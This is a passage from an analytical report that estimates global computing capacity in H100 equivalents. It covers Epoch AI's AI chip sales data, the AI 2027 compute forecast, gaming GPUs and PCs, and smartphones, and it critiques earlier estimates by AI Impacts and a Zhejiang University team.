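| Announced January 2026 | over 15 million | over 29,700 | over 14,800 | sold, published |
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 39,600 | 19,800 | sold, published |
| End of 2025 | 16 million | 31,700 | 15,800 | running, published |
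| Mid-2026 | about 33 million | 65,000 | 33,000 | sold, derived |
| Mid-2026 | about 26 million | 51,000 | 26,000 | running, derived |

The figure of over 15 million comes from Epoch AI's announcement of the database, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, Epoch AI published the data on January 8, 2026. The figure was a round minimum based on sales data that ended the previous autumn, so it doesn't describe the stock in January.

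In a later analysis of who uses the world's AI computing power, Epoch AI estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running.

The mid-2026 figure is derived from two Epoch AI results. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that total 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Multiplying the mid-2025 sum by 2.6 gives 33 million H100e, or 32 million after correcting the Trainium2 count. A second estimate uses growth in sales. The table shows about 9 million H100e sold in the year to mid-2025. If sales the following year were 2.5 times as large, the total would be about 35 million, or 34 million with the same correction.

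*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that the sites Epoch AI tracks hold about 12 million H100e and account for 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. Together, these figures would imply a world total of 44 million H100e in July 2026. But the 12 million includes sites under construction, so part of it may not exist yet. If the 27% refers only to finished capacity, a world total of 33 million would put about 9 million H100e at these sites, which seems more likely than a total of 44 million.

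### Chips sold, running and retired

Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. It assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold, so the estimate is roughly the number sold by the end of September. The January table gives 16.5 million for that date, or about 16 million after the Trainium2 correction.

The length of the lag matters because sales are growing so fast. With a lag of two quarters, the number of chips running at the end of 2025 would be 12.6 million, the total sold by mid-2025. That is less than two thirds of what chipmakers had sold by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes the lag for Nvidia's chips only as "several" months, so the figures for running chips are considerably less certain than those for sales. The mid-2026 figure of 26 million in the table above again assumes a lag of one quarter.

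Amazon's disclosure uses the word "landed," which could mean delivered or operating. Epoch AI treats it as delivered, to match its other data. The two readings might differ by 10% of Amazon's chips.

Epoch AI's totals include retired chips, but this is a much smaller problem for now. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. If every chip stopped working three years after its sale, the total at the end of 2025 would lose only the chips sold in 2022, about 280,000 H100e or 1.4%. By mid-2026, the loss would be about 2%. Even if chips lasted just two years, the total at the end of 2025 would fall by only 8%.

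Chips over three years old will make up a larger share of all chips ever sold if growth slows. Their share is about 6% after sales have grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time, but would be 12.5% if sales only doubled each year. Counting retired chips in the total would then start to distort it about as much as the errors in Nvidia's prices do.

### How fast the total is growing

Epoch AI wrote in January 2026 that available computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October 2026, Josh You estimated growth at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

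The two trends differ mainly in the period they cover. Epoch AI describes the 3.3-fold rate as growth in total capacity but fitted the trend to quarterly sales, as the later analysis did. The earlier trend includes 2023, when cloud companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold that year. The earlier rate also has a wide 90% interval, from 2.7 to 4.1.

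Quarterly sales and the total stock grow at the same rate only if that rate has been steady for some time. When growth in sales slows, growth in the stock slows later, because each quarter's sales are still large compared with everything sold before. In the table, the stock grew about 4.4-fold in 2024 (a little less after allowing for makers added to the data that year) and about threefold in 2025. In the year to mid-2026 it grew 2.6-fold, close to the 2.5-fold growth in sales.

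It isn't clear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI found some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they weren't statistically significant and may also reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but recorded no revenue from it in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* page estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before, in about 800,000 chips. For the same quarter of 2025, the sales table lists about 780,000 TPUs, equivalent to 800,000 H100e. If both estimates are right, Broadcom shipped almost the same number of chips in the two quarters, and the 2.5-fold increase in computing power came almost entirely from newer TPU models.

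If total additions also kept to the 2.5-fold rate, they came to 9 to 10 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, which would bring the stock to about 42 million at the end of September, or 83,000 EOPS at 8 bits. A pause between Nvidia generations could make this extrapolation a few million H100e too high.

### Why inference capacity grew faster

Li's main result is that "agentic inference capacity" grew 4.6-fold in the same year that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agentic inference means running trained models for AI agents that work through long tasks. The 4.6-fold figure is based on Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as arithmetic speed.

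A model produces text one piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read large amounts of data from memory. Its arithmetic units are often idle until the data arrives. A new chip with faster memory and better links to its neighbors can therefore serve many more users than would be expected from its peak arithmetic rate (FLOP/s). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also note that inference performance can improve much more than FLOP/s.

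The index is a better guide to how much work data centers can do for AI agents, but it can't be combined with a total of peak ratings. Multiplying the mid-2025 stock by 4.6 would give 58 million H100e, about 25 million more than the chips' peak ratings support. Using the index to compare data centers fairly with gaming cards or phones would require the same index for those devices, including their memory and the much slower links between them.

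### The AI 2027 estimate

A second estimate of the stock, about 10 million H100e in early 2025, comes from the *Compute Forecast* of AI 2027, a scenario of future AI development that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. The forecast used the total area of AI chips produced, multiplied by their average performance per unit of area, rather than revenue. For 2024, a chip area equal to 5.5 million H100s, at 0.9 times the H100's performance per unit of area, gives about 5 million H100e.

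Epoch AI's table gives 6.9 million for the end of 2024 and 9.6 million for the end of March 2025. The forecast's 10 million for "early 2025" is about 45% above the first figure and 4% above the second, so the date is too vague for a close comparison. The yearly figures are more useful if AI 2027's cumulative totals are for the end of each year.

| | AI 2027 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total at end of 2023 | 4 million | 1.6 million |
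| Added in 2024 | 5 million | 5.3 million |
| Total at end of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.9 million |
| Total at end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |

The two methods give nearly the same figure for chips added in 2024, so the gap between their totals at the end of that year comes from chips made earlier. Some of the gap exists because AI 2027 is meant to cover all AI chips, while Epoch AI omits Nvidia's sales before 2022 and several makers' sales before 2024. Those omissions might total half a million H100e, or perhaps somewhat more.

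AI 2027 also measures H100e in bit-operations, which doubles the H100e rating of Google's TPU v4. The effect is small because the TPU v4s in Epoch AI's data total less than 40,000 H100e.

Together these differences explain less than half of the 2.4 million gap at the end of 2023. Counting chips when they leave the factory, rather than when customers receive them, could explain more of it. But it would also raise Epoch AI's figure for 2024 well above AI 2027's 5 million, so the two estimates would no longer agree for that year. AI 2027 probably overestimated the number of older chips. Its figures imply that about 2 million H100e existed before 2023, while Epoch AI's data, including the rough allowance for earlier Nvidia sales, suggest about half a million.

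Epoch AI's total has since overtaken AI 2027's forecast. It was about 10% higher at the end of 2025, and the extrapolated 42 million for September 2026 is already above the 40 million that AI 2027 forecast for 2026 as a whole.

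## Gaming graphics cards and personal computers

In April 2023, AI Impacts estimated that the world's GPUs had a combined FP32 peak of 3,950 EFLOPS (3.95×10^21 FLOP/s), equal to the FP32 peak of about 48 million RTX 4090 gaming cards or 59 million H100s. The estimate covers gaming cards, data-center GPUs and probably integrated graphics. A device count for gaming hardware alone gives about 3,400 EFLOPS for the end of 2025.

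### The AI Impacts estimate

AI Impacts used the top-down method, combining yearly GPU market revenue, FP32 FLOP/s per dollar and the share of each year's GPUs still working in early 2023. It took market figures for 2017 to 2022 from consulting firms and extrapolated them to other years.

The survival rates come from anecdotal claims that GPUs last five years under heavy use and seven or more under moderate use. AI Impacts assumed normally distributed lifetimes with a mean of six years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. On that assumption, 84% of GPUs still work after four and a half years, half after six and 16% after seven and a half. The low and high estimates change every input at once.

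| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market before 2017 | exponential growth | slow linear growth | no growth from 2010 |
| Market in 2023 | same as 2022 | continued linear growth | exponential growth |
| FLOP/s per dollar | trend for machine-learning GPUs | trend for all GPUs | trend for the best-value GPUs |
| GPU lifetime | mean of 3 years | mean of 6 years | every GPU since 2010 still exists |
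| Total, FP32 | 1.40×10^21 | 3.95×10^21 | 7.71×10^21 |

AI Impacts then added 2.93×10^19 FLOP/s for Google's TPUs. Google had said that its Oklahoma data center had 9×10^18 FLOP/s of TPU capacity. AI Impacts assumed that each of the seven Google data centers with TPUs had the same number of chips, split equally where a site had two versions. The low TPU figure counts Oklahoma alone, and the high one counts all seven sites at Oklahoma's capacity. With TPUs included, the best guess is 3.98×10^21 FLOP/s, and the range is 1.41×10^21 to 7.77×10^21 FLOP/s.

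The TPU figure is in BF16, and the GPU figure is in FP32. AI Impacts considered the formats similar enough to add because they cover the same range of values, but chips can run at different speeds in formats with the same range. The mistake barely affects the sum, since TPUs make up only 0.7% of it, but it would matter in a comparison of Google's capacity with everyone else's based on the two figures.

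A bigger problem is that the method applies the same performance-per-dollar trend to consumer and data-center GPUs. At about $30,000, an H100 provides 2.2 billion FP32 FLOP/s per dollar, while the RTX 5070 gaming card provides 56 billion at its $550 list price (Murtaza, 2026, *The RTX 5070 is now the most popular GPU on Steam*). These chips are newer than most of those AI Impacts counted, but they show how much the method could overestimate the computing power bought with data-center revenue.

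Data centers actually accounted for very little of the FP32 total. Epoch AI's sales data, with an allowance for earlier chips, suggest that data centers had about half a million H100e at the end of 2022. If all of that capacity came from A100s, it would amount to 1.6 million chips and 31 EFLOPS in FP32, under 1% of the AI Impacts total. The AI Impacts estimate therefore mostly covers consumer hardware, although its title mentions TPUs.

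It's harder to tell which consumer hardware the market data cover. The integrated graphics seem to include Apple's, so the data could cover phones as well as laptops.

AI Impacts also checked its result against PaLM, a Google language model trained over 64 days. Training PaLM used about 0.01% of the estimated world capacity, which AI Impacts considered plausible. This is a weak test, because a total ten times larger or smaller would also have given a plausible share. According to a note from December 2024, the analysis didn't distinguish typical from maximum performance, and its figures are probably maximums.

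### How many graphics cards are in use

Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, publishes quarterly shipment figures for desktop graphics cards. Its latest release, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026), puts shipments at 11.2 million cards for July to September 2026 and 44.8 million in 2025.

| Desktop cards, millions | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
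|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | | | | 38 (assumed) |
| 2023 | | 6.3 (derived) | | | 30 (assumed) |
| 2024 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 8.1 | | 35 (assumed) |
| 2025 | 9.1 (derived) | 11.6 | 12.0 | 11.5 | 44.8 |
| 2026 | 11.4 (derived) | 12.5 | 11.2 | | |

The firm's 2024 figures appear in TechPowerUp (2024) and I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024). Its 2025 figures appear in I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* (2025), Peddie (2025), *Global add-in board market*, and a later I-Connect007 report. Its figures for the second quarter of 2026 appear in Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* (2026).

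The 2023 figure of 30 million cards is derived from growth rates. TechPowerUp reported that Nvidia had 88% of the market in the second quarter of 2024 and shipped 61.9% more cards than a year earlier, while AMD shipped 3% more. These rates imply that about 6.3 million cards were shipped in the second quarter of 2023. The yearly figure assumes that sales recovered steadily from there to the 8.7 million of early 2024.

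TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back* (2026) describes the 12.5 million cards sold in the second quarter of 2026 as the most since early 2022. Quarterly sales must therefore have started 2022 at about that level or higher and fallen by about half within little more than a year. That makes 38 million cards a reasonable guess for all of 2022, though it could easily be off by 5 million.

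These shipments include cards that people bought for cryptocurrency mining or AI work. They still count as consumer hardware here, though they may wear out sooner and many are never used for gaming.

The total for 2022 to 2025 is about 148 million cards. The number still in use is less certain. Jon Peddie Research sells its installed-base figures in a $3,000 report, but some of its press releases include a forecast. In December 2024, it expected 119 million cards to be in use at the end of 2028. Nine months later, it raised that forecast by 37%, to 163 million. Its mid-2026 release forecast 193 million for 2030. Because the 2028 forecast changed so much, these figures are a weak basis for estimating how many cards are in use now.

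The estimate below uses 150 million desktop cards for the end of 2025, which is near the middle of those forecasts and equals about four years of shipments. The AI Impacts lifetimes would give a higher figure, around 230 million if shipments before 2022 averaged 40 million a year. But those lifetimes describe when GPUs fail, and owners often stop using cards that still work.

Laptop GPUs are harder to count. Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* estimated sales of about 20 million discrete GPUs (those separate from the main processor) for desktops and laptops in the second quarter of 2026. Subtracting 12.5 million desktop cards leaves about 7.5 million in laptops.

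Other data from the same firm suggest a lower number. The article gives total PC GPU shipments, including integrated graphics, as 75.5 million. Peddie (2026), in *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*, reported 61.4 million PC processors for the next quarter, down 2.5%, so the second quarter had about 63 million. If every processor had integrated graphics, that would leave 12.5 million discrete GPUs, all accounted for by desktop cards. Some processors have no graphics, so the true number of discrete GPUs is higher. For it to reach 20 million, 7.5 million processors would have to lack graphics, which is more than half the number of desktop processors shipped that quarter.

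The user survey from Steam, the largest PC game store, gives a figure in between. It shows about 35 laptop GPUs for every 100 desktop cards among Nvidia's last three generations. Applying that ratio to shipments since 2022 gives about 3 million laptop GPUs a quarter. The estimate is therefore based on 50 million laptop GPUs in use, but the true figure could be half or double that.

Nvidia said in early 2024 that more than 100 million PCs had one of its RTX chips. If the 200 million devices assumed here follow the Steam mix, about 72% of them, or 144 million, would have one almost two years later, which is consistent with Nvidia's figure.

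### What the Steam survey adds

Shipment figures don't measure how fast the cards are. The November 2025 survey from Steam (2025) lists the share of participating PCs with each common GPU model, in enough detail to use the shares as weights. The next table groups the survey's discrete GPUs and gives each group's average peak rate in trillions of operations per second per device, based on the makers' ratings for the individual models.

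| Group | Share of Steam PCs | FP32 | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 50 desktop cards | 7.2% | 36.1 | 72 | 289 |
| RTX 40 desktop cards | 14.3% | 31.4 | 63 | 252 |
| RTX 30 desktop cards | 15.5% | 17.5 | 35 | 140 |
| RTX 20 | 5.0% | 8.0 | 32 | 128 |
| Older or cheaper Nvidia (GTX and GT) | 13.4% | 4.2 | 4 | 4 |
| AMD Radeon RX | 7.8% | 17.7 | 35 | 35 |
| Weighted average of the rows above | 63.3% | 19 | 39 | 140 |
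| RTX laptop GPUs | 13.0% | 11.5 | 23 | 92 |

For the RTX 30, 40 and 50 series, the 16-bit rate with 32-bit sums is twice the FP32 rate, and the 8-bit rate is eight times the FP32 rate. For the RTX 20 series, the multiples are four and sixteen. GTX and GT cards have no tensor cores, so the table uses their FP32 rate for every format, which slightly understates the performance of the newer GTX and GT cards. For AMD cards, the table uses twice the FP32 rate for both 16-bit and 8-bit.

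Laptop ratings are approximate because laptop makers choose how much power a GPU may draw, and the same model can run much faster in a thicker machine. The survey lists older laptop GPUs under the same names as desktop cards, so the desktop rows include a few laptop GPUs.

The recent RTX 40 and 50 cards are about a third of the desktop cards in the table but provide 58% of the FP32 capacity and 64% of the 8-bit capacity. The older GTX and GT cards are a fifth of the cards but provide under 1% of the 8-bit capacity. Errors in the number of old cards therefore have little effect on the total, provided that the number of recent ones is right.

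The survey covers only Steam users who agree to take part, and people who play games on Steam probably have faster cards than owners who don't. An office desktop with a cheap card for extra monitors counts in shipments but may never appear on Steam. This bias makes the weighted average too high. There is also some bias the other way, since an RTX 5090 bought for AI work may never appear on Steam either.

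Monthly results can jump for reasons unrelated to the hardware people own. Murtaza reported that the RTX 5070 had a 5.86% share in September 2026. Two months later it had 3.68%, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026), which linked the earlier lead to a spike in Simplified Chinese users. Club386's *Valve’s latest Steam Hardware Survey is massively out of whack* (2026) described a more extreme case in February 2026, when the share of Simplified Chinese users rose by over 30 percentage points.

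Steam's November 2025 table has none of AMD's RX 9000 cards, so the estimate leaves them out of the average. Tom's Hardware's *Radeon RX 9070 XT finally appears in Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) reports that the RX 9070 XT, AMD's fastest recent card, entered the table in May 2026 with a 1.35% share, although it had been on sale since March 2025. Steam may have been listing such cards under generic names like "AMD Radeon Graphics".

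Neither problem changes the average much. Adding the RX 9070 XT at its later share raises the desktop average by about 3% in FP32. Adding 2.3 points to the RTX 5070's share, roughly the amount it fell between September and October 2026, raises the average by 2%. The number of cards in use is a far larger source of error.

### A worked total for gaming GPUs

The following estimate is this report's own calculation. It multiplies the number of devices in use at the end of 2025 by the average rates from the November 2025 survey.

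In dense 16-bit operations, 150 million desktop cards at 39 TFLOPS each provide 5,850 EFLOPS. The 50 million laptop GPUs at 23 TFLOPS each provide another 1,150 EFLOPS, for a total of 7,000 EFLOPS. Dividing by the H100's 989 TFLOPS gives 7.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

In FP32, the desktop cards provide 2,850 EFLOPS and the laptops 575, or about 3,400 together. At 8 bits, the desktop cards provide 21,000 EOPS and the laptops 4,600, or 25,600 together. This 8-bit total equals 12.9 million H100e, almost twice the 16-bit figure, because switching from 16 to 8 bits speeds up gaming cards more than it speeds up the H100.

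The low case assumes 100 million desktop cards and 25 million laptop GPUs, with average rates a quarter below the Steam averages. The high case assumes 220 million desktop cards and 100 million laptop GPUs at the Steam averages.

| End of 2025 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop cards in use | 100 million | 150 million | 220 million |
| Laptop GPUs in use | 25 million | 50 million | 100 million |
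| FP32, EFLOPS | 1,600 | 3,400 | 5,300 |
| 16-bit, EFLOPS | 3,400 | 7,000 | 10,900 |
| 8-bit, EOPS | 12,200 | 25,600 | 40,000 |
| H100e at 16 bits | 3.4 million | 7.1 million | 11.0 million |
| H100e at 8 bits | 6.2 million | 12.9 million | 20.2 million |

Shipments give the high desktop count some support. Roughly 110 million desktop cards shipped from 2023 to 2025. If two thirds of them were RTX 40 or 50 models and all of those are still in use, their one-third share on Steam would imply about 215 million desktop cards in total. But Steam users probably own more than their share of new cards, so the additional cards in the high count would mostly be old and slow. The high case applies the full Steam average to them, so it overstates the computing power of that number of devices.

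The device count gives about 1,500 EFLOPS for 2025, assuming that the year's 44.8 million desktop cards averaged 30 TFLOPS and that about 12 million laptop GPUs averaged 12. Nvidia's gaming revenue provides a partial check. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's full-year Gaming revenue hit a record $16 billion* covers the fiscal year to January 2026. At the RTX 5070's list-price rate of 56 billion FLOP/s per dollar, $16 billion would buy 900 EFLOPS in FP32. Nvidia receives only part of a card's retail price, and if it received half, the same revenue would correspond to 1,800 EFLOPS.

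Card prices suggest that 30 TFLOPS is a reasonable average. Peddie put the market for desktop cards at $8.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or about $730 a card. At the RTX 5070's list price per TFLOPS, $730 would buy 41 TFLOPS, but the actual average was probably lower because many buyers paid more than list price and the most expensive cards tend to offer less performance per dollar.

By the middle of 2026, another 24 million desktop cards had shipped. At 30 TFLOPS each, they would add about 700 EFLOPS in FP32, 1,400 at 16 bits and 5,800 EOPS at 8 bits. If new laptops roughly offset the devices that people stopped using, the central total becomes 8,400 EFLOPS at 16 bits (8.5 million H100e) and 31,400 EOPS at 8 bits (15.8 million H100e).

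Removing every card launched since late 2022 from the Steam mix allows a rough comparison with AI Impacts. The remaining cards average about 11 TFLOPS in FP32 for desktops and 10 for laptops. If the number of devices was the same in early 2023, gaming GPUs had about 2,100 EFLOPS then. The AI Impacts best guess of 3,950 EFLOPS is almost twice that, but its scope is wider. Integrated graphics in other PCs might have added another 1,000 EFLOPS, and phones would add more. The AI Impacts figure is therefore plausible for all GPUs but probably much too high for gaming cards alone.

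### PCs without gaming cards

At the third-quarter 2026 rate of 61.4 million a quarter, PC makers buy about 245 million processors a year. If PCs last five years, about 1.2 billion are in use. Subtracting the 200 million with gaming GPUs leaves about a billion, most of which rely on integrated graphics. Assuming a life of four or six years instead would lower or raise that remainder by about a quarter.

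Most integrated graphics are slow. Intel's UHD Graphics 620, from 2017, reaches about 0.4 TFLOPS in FP32, and the newer Iris Xe reaches about 2. Both still appear in the Steam survey. At an average of 1 TFLOPS each, a billion PCs would provide 1,000 EFLOPS. Many of these chips run twice as fast at 16 bits, which would give 2,000 EFLOPS. Some newer chips are faster still at 8 bits, but many older ones aren't, so the total below uses 2 TOPS per PC at 8 bits.

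Macs need a separate count because Peddie's GPU market shares cover only AMD, Intel and Nvidia. Steam's survey is a poor basis for that count, since Macs make up just 2% of surveyed PCs and most Mac owners don't play games on Steam. A reasonable assumption is that there are 100 million Macs with Apple's own chips, which Apple introduced in late 2020. The GPU in the first of these chips, the M1, is rated at 2.6 TFLOPS in FP32. Larger and newer versions are faster, so assuming an average of 4 TFLOPS gives a total of 400 EFLOPS. Apple's Neural Engine, the NPU in these chips, went from 11 TOPS in the M1 to 38 in the M4. Assuming an average of 18 TOPS gives a total of 1,800 EOPS.

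Recent Windows laptops may also contain a fast NPU. Microsoft requires at least 40 TOPS for its "Copilot+" PCs, which went on sale in mid-2024. PC makers bought roughly 370 million processors between then and the end of 2025. If a tenth of these had such an NPU, the roughly 40 million NPUs would provide 1,800 EOPS at 45 TOPS each. If a quarter had one, the total would be about 4,200 EOPS. Many earlier NPUs reach only about 10 TOPS, so even 100 million of them would add just 1,000 EOPS.

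Advertised totals for these laptops can lead to double counting. Intel advertised up to 120 "platform TOPS" for its Core Ultra 200V processors, of which the NPU provides 48, the GPU 67 and the CPU 5. Adding 48 to that total would count the NPU twice. The table below avoids this by counting only one circuit per PC in each format. At 8 bits, it counts the NPU for Macs and Copilot+ PCs and the integrated GPU for the rest. It leaves out NPUs in laptops that also have a gaming GPU.

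| End of 2025, PCs without gaming GPUs | FP32, EFLOPS | 16-bit, EFLOPS | 8-bit, EOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated graphics | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Macs | 400 | 400 | 1,800 |
| Copilot+ NPUs | | | 1,800 |
| Total | 1,400 | 2,400 | 5,500 |

The 16-bit column omits NPUs because makers often give only an 8-bit rating. If Copilot+ NPUs run half as fast at 16 bits, they would add about 900 EFLOPS.

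These roughly one billion machines therefore add about 40% to the gaming total in FP32, a third at 16 bits and a fifth at 8 bits. At 8 bits, they come to 2.8 million H100e, and doubling that would still leave them well below the central estimate for gaming GPUs. Only a small minority of the machines have fast NPUs, but these NPUs provide a third of the 8-bit total, and their share is likely to rise as people replace older laptops.

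New processors probably added about 1,000 EOPS of NPU capacity in the first half of 2026, assuming that a fifth of the roughly 120 million had a 45-TOPS NPU. All PCs together would then have had about 38,000 EOPS at 8 bits (19 million H100e) and about 10,800 EFLOPS at 16 bits (11 million H100e) by mid-2026.

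## Smartphones

At the end of 2025, the GPUs in the world's 4.7 billion smartphones had a combined FP32 peak of roughly 4,500 EFLOPS. That is more than the total for gaming GPUs, but about half of a Zhejiang University team's estimate for phones from earlier that year. The phones' NPUs totaled about 38,000 EOPS at 8 bits. Both totals are rougher than those for graphics cards, because phones have no obvious equivalent of the Steam survey to show which chips people are using.

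### The Zhejiang University estimate

In *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025), Shen, Zhu and colleagues argued that phones and other edge devices could together train large language models. They estimated phones' computing power by multiplying each brand's yearly shipments by the average rating of its chips. The shipment figures came from a market research firm and the ratings from NanoReview, a website that compares gadgets.

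| Year | Phones shipped | Total, EFLOPS | Implied average per phone, TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,265 million | 817 | 0.65 |
| 2021 | 1,350 million | 1,637 | 1.21 |
| 2022 | 1,193 million | 1,788 | 1.50 |
| 2023 | 1,142 million | 2,278 | 1.99 |
| 2024 | 1,223 million | 2,758 | 2.26 |
| All five years | 6,173 million | 9,278 | 1.50 |

The Chinese brand OPPO shipped 103.6 million phones in 2024, and Shen and colleagues list its chips at 3.38 to 4.95 TFLOPS. Multiplying shipments by the midpoint, 4.165 TFLOPS, gives 431.5 EFLOPS, and the published figure is 432. The same calculation reproduces all 30 brand figures to within 4%, so the arithmetic is sound. But a midpoint doesn't reflect how many phones have each chip.

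The ratings appear to be FP32 rates for the phones' GPUs. The 2024 iPhone range of 1.91 to 2.29 TFLOPS matches the ratings that *iOS as Acceleration* (2025) lists for Apple's A18 and A18 Pro chips, separately from the ratings for their NPUs.

### Phones no longer in use

The 9,278 EFLOPS covers all of the roughly 6.2 billion phones sold in those five years, but fewer phones are in use. TechInsights' *Narrative* put the installed base at 4.7 billion in 2025, up 2% from the year before. MacTech's *report nearly one in four active smartphones is an iphone* (2026), which summarizes data from Counterpoint Research, also gives growth of 2%, along with a replacement cycle of nearly four years. That cycle is consistent with the installed base, since phone makers shipped about 4.8 billion phones from 2022 to 2025.

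Some researchers use much higher counts. *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (2025) cites over 6.5 billion smartphones, and Shen and colleagues assume 8 billion users when they estimate how much data phones generate. With sales of about 1.2 billion a year, phones would have to last more than five years on average for 6.5 billion to be in use, and almost seven years for 8 billion.

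About 4.6 billion phones were in use in 2024, three quarters of the number that Shen and colleagues counted. If the unused phones came equally from all five years, excluding them would lower the total by a quarter, to 6,900 EFLOPS. If they were the oldest ones, the total would fall by only 13%, to 8,100 EFLOPS, because phones from 2020 contribute little computing power.

### Flagship chips in cheap phones

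The chip ratings are a bigger problem. For 2024, Shen and colleagues assume that every phone from several brands has a near-flagship chip, so their total may not be the "reliable lower bound" they call it. Their lowest rating for OPPO that year is 3.38 TFLOPS, almost ten times the 0.346 TFLOPS that *iOS as Acceleration* lists for the Snapdragon 6 Gen 1, a mid-range chip from 2022.

OPPO sells many cheap phones. The market research firm Canalys reported that OPPO's best-selling model in Southeast Asia in 2024 was the A18, a budget phone unrelated to Apple's chip of the same name. IDC (2025), another market research firm, attributed Chinese brands' expansion in Europe and Africa to their low-end and mid-range devices.

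Samsung's ratings have the same flaw. Shen and colleagues list its chips at 0.49 to 2.01 TFLOPS for 2022, a range wide enough to include cheap phones, and at 3.38 to 3.41 TFLOPS for 2024. Samsung's average rises 2.7-fold in those two years, mostly because the 2024 range excludes cheap phones.

It seems very unlikely that all 495 million phones Samsung, Xiaomi and OPPO shipped in 2024 had at least 3.38 TFLOPS, as their ratings imply. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global Premium Smartphone Share Climbs to 25% in 2024 as Premiumization Continues*, phones priced at $600 or more made up a quarter of sales that year. That is only about 300 million phones, including iPhones. Price is an imperfect guide to speed, since some cheaper phones have fast chips.

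These three brands account for 69% of the 2024 total, so the total depends heavily on their ratings. If a quarter of their phones had the chips that Shen and colleagues assumed and the rest averaged 0.5 TFLOPS, the 2024 total would fall from 2,758 to about 1,520 EFLOPS, or 1.2 TFLOPS per phone.

That is close to the 1.38 TFLOPS that Shen and colleagues give as the average phone performance in 2024. But their total for the year implies an average of 2.26 TFLOPS. Multiplying 1.38 TFLOPS by the year's shipments would give only 1,690 EFLOPS. They don't explain the difference. The lower figure might be an average across chip models rather than phones sold, but it looks more realistic.

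Shen and colleagues also write that the computing power of smartphones grows by 20% a year, but the averages implied by their table grow by 37% a year. Much of the increase comes in 2021, when the yearly total doubled although shipments rose only 7%. Apple's rating went from 0.65 to about 1.8 TFLOPS. Some of the early ratings may therefore be too low, which would offset a small part of the later excess.

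### How many H100s the phones equal

Shen and colleagues rate the H100 at 59.3 TFLOPS in FP32, below Nvidia's figure of 67. The 9,278 EFLOPS equals 156 million H100s at their rating, but 9.4 million at the H100's 16-bit matrix rate of 989 TFLOPS.

The first comparison leaves out the matrix units that do nearly all of an H100's AI work. The second understates the phones' computing power because it compares their FP32 rate with the H100's 16-bit rate. Many phone GPUs run faster at 16 bits, and Qualcomm's, which are in many Android phones, generally run twice as fast. Doubling the rate of every phone except iPhones, whose GPUs probably gain little, raises the total to 16,600 EFLOPS, or 16.8 million H100e. That is almost 80% more than the 9.4 million, but still about a ninth of the FP32 figure.

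The same choice affects the paper's practical claims. Shen and colleagues calculate that about 30 iPhones match one H100, and that 60,723 phones with 2 TFLOPS each could match the 2,048 GPUs used to train DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model. At 16 bits, matching one H100 takes 250 to 500 such phones, depending on whether the phones' GPUs run faster at that precision. Matching all 2,048 GPUs takes 500,000 to a million phones, even if every phone runs at its peak and exchanging data takes no time.

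### A corrected total for phone GPUs

A better estimate starts from the phones in use and treats iPhones separately. Nearly a quarter of the 4.7 billion phones are iPhones, or about 1.1 billion. *iOS as Acceleration* lists Apple's 2019 chip at 0.63 TFLOPS and its fastest 2024 chip at 2.29 TFLOPS, so 1.5 TFLOPS is a reasonable average for iPhones of all ages.

The computing power of the other 3.6 billion phones is harder to estimate. If a fifth have flagship-class chips averaging 2.5 TFLOPS and the rest average 0.4, the overall average is about 0.8 TFLOPS. The table assumes that these phones, unlike iPhones, run twice as fast at 16 bits.

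| End of 2025 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average iPhone, FP32 TFLOPS | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Average other phone, FP32 TFLOPS | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| All phones, FP32 EFLOPS | 3,100 | 4,500 | 6,700 |
| All phones, 16-bit EFLOPS | 4,900 | 7,400 | 11,300 |
| H100e at 16 bits | 5.0 million | 7.5 million | 11.5 million |

Even the high case is well below 9,278 EFLOPS in FP32, although it includes phones sold in 2025.

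Individual chip ratings add to the uncertainty. *iOS as Acceleration* lists Qualcomm's 2022 flagship chip, the Snapdragon 8 Gen 2, at 3.48 TFLOPS. *Characterizing Mobile SoC for Accelerating Heterogeneous LLM Inference* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives a peak of 2.8 TFLOPS for that chip's successor, the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3. A newer flagship is unlikely to be slower, so probably at least one rating is wrong or the two use different methods.

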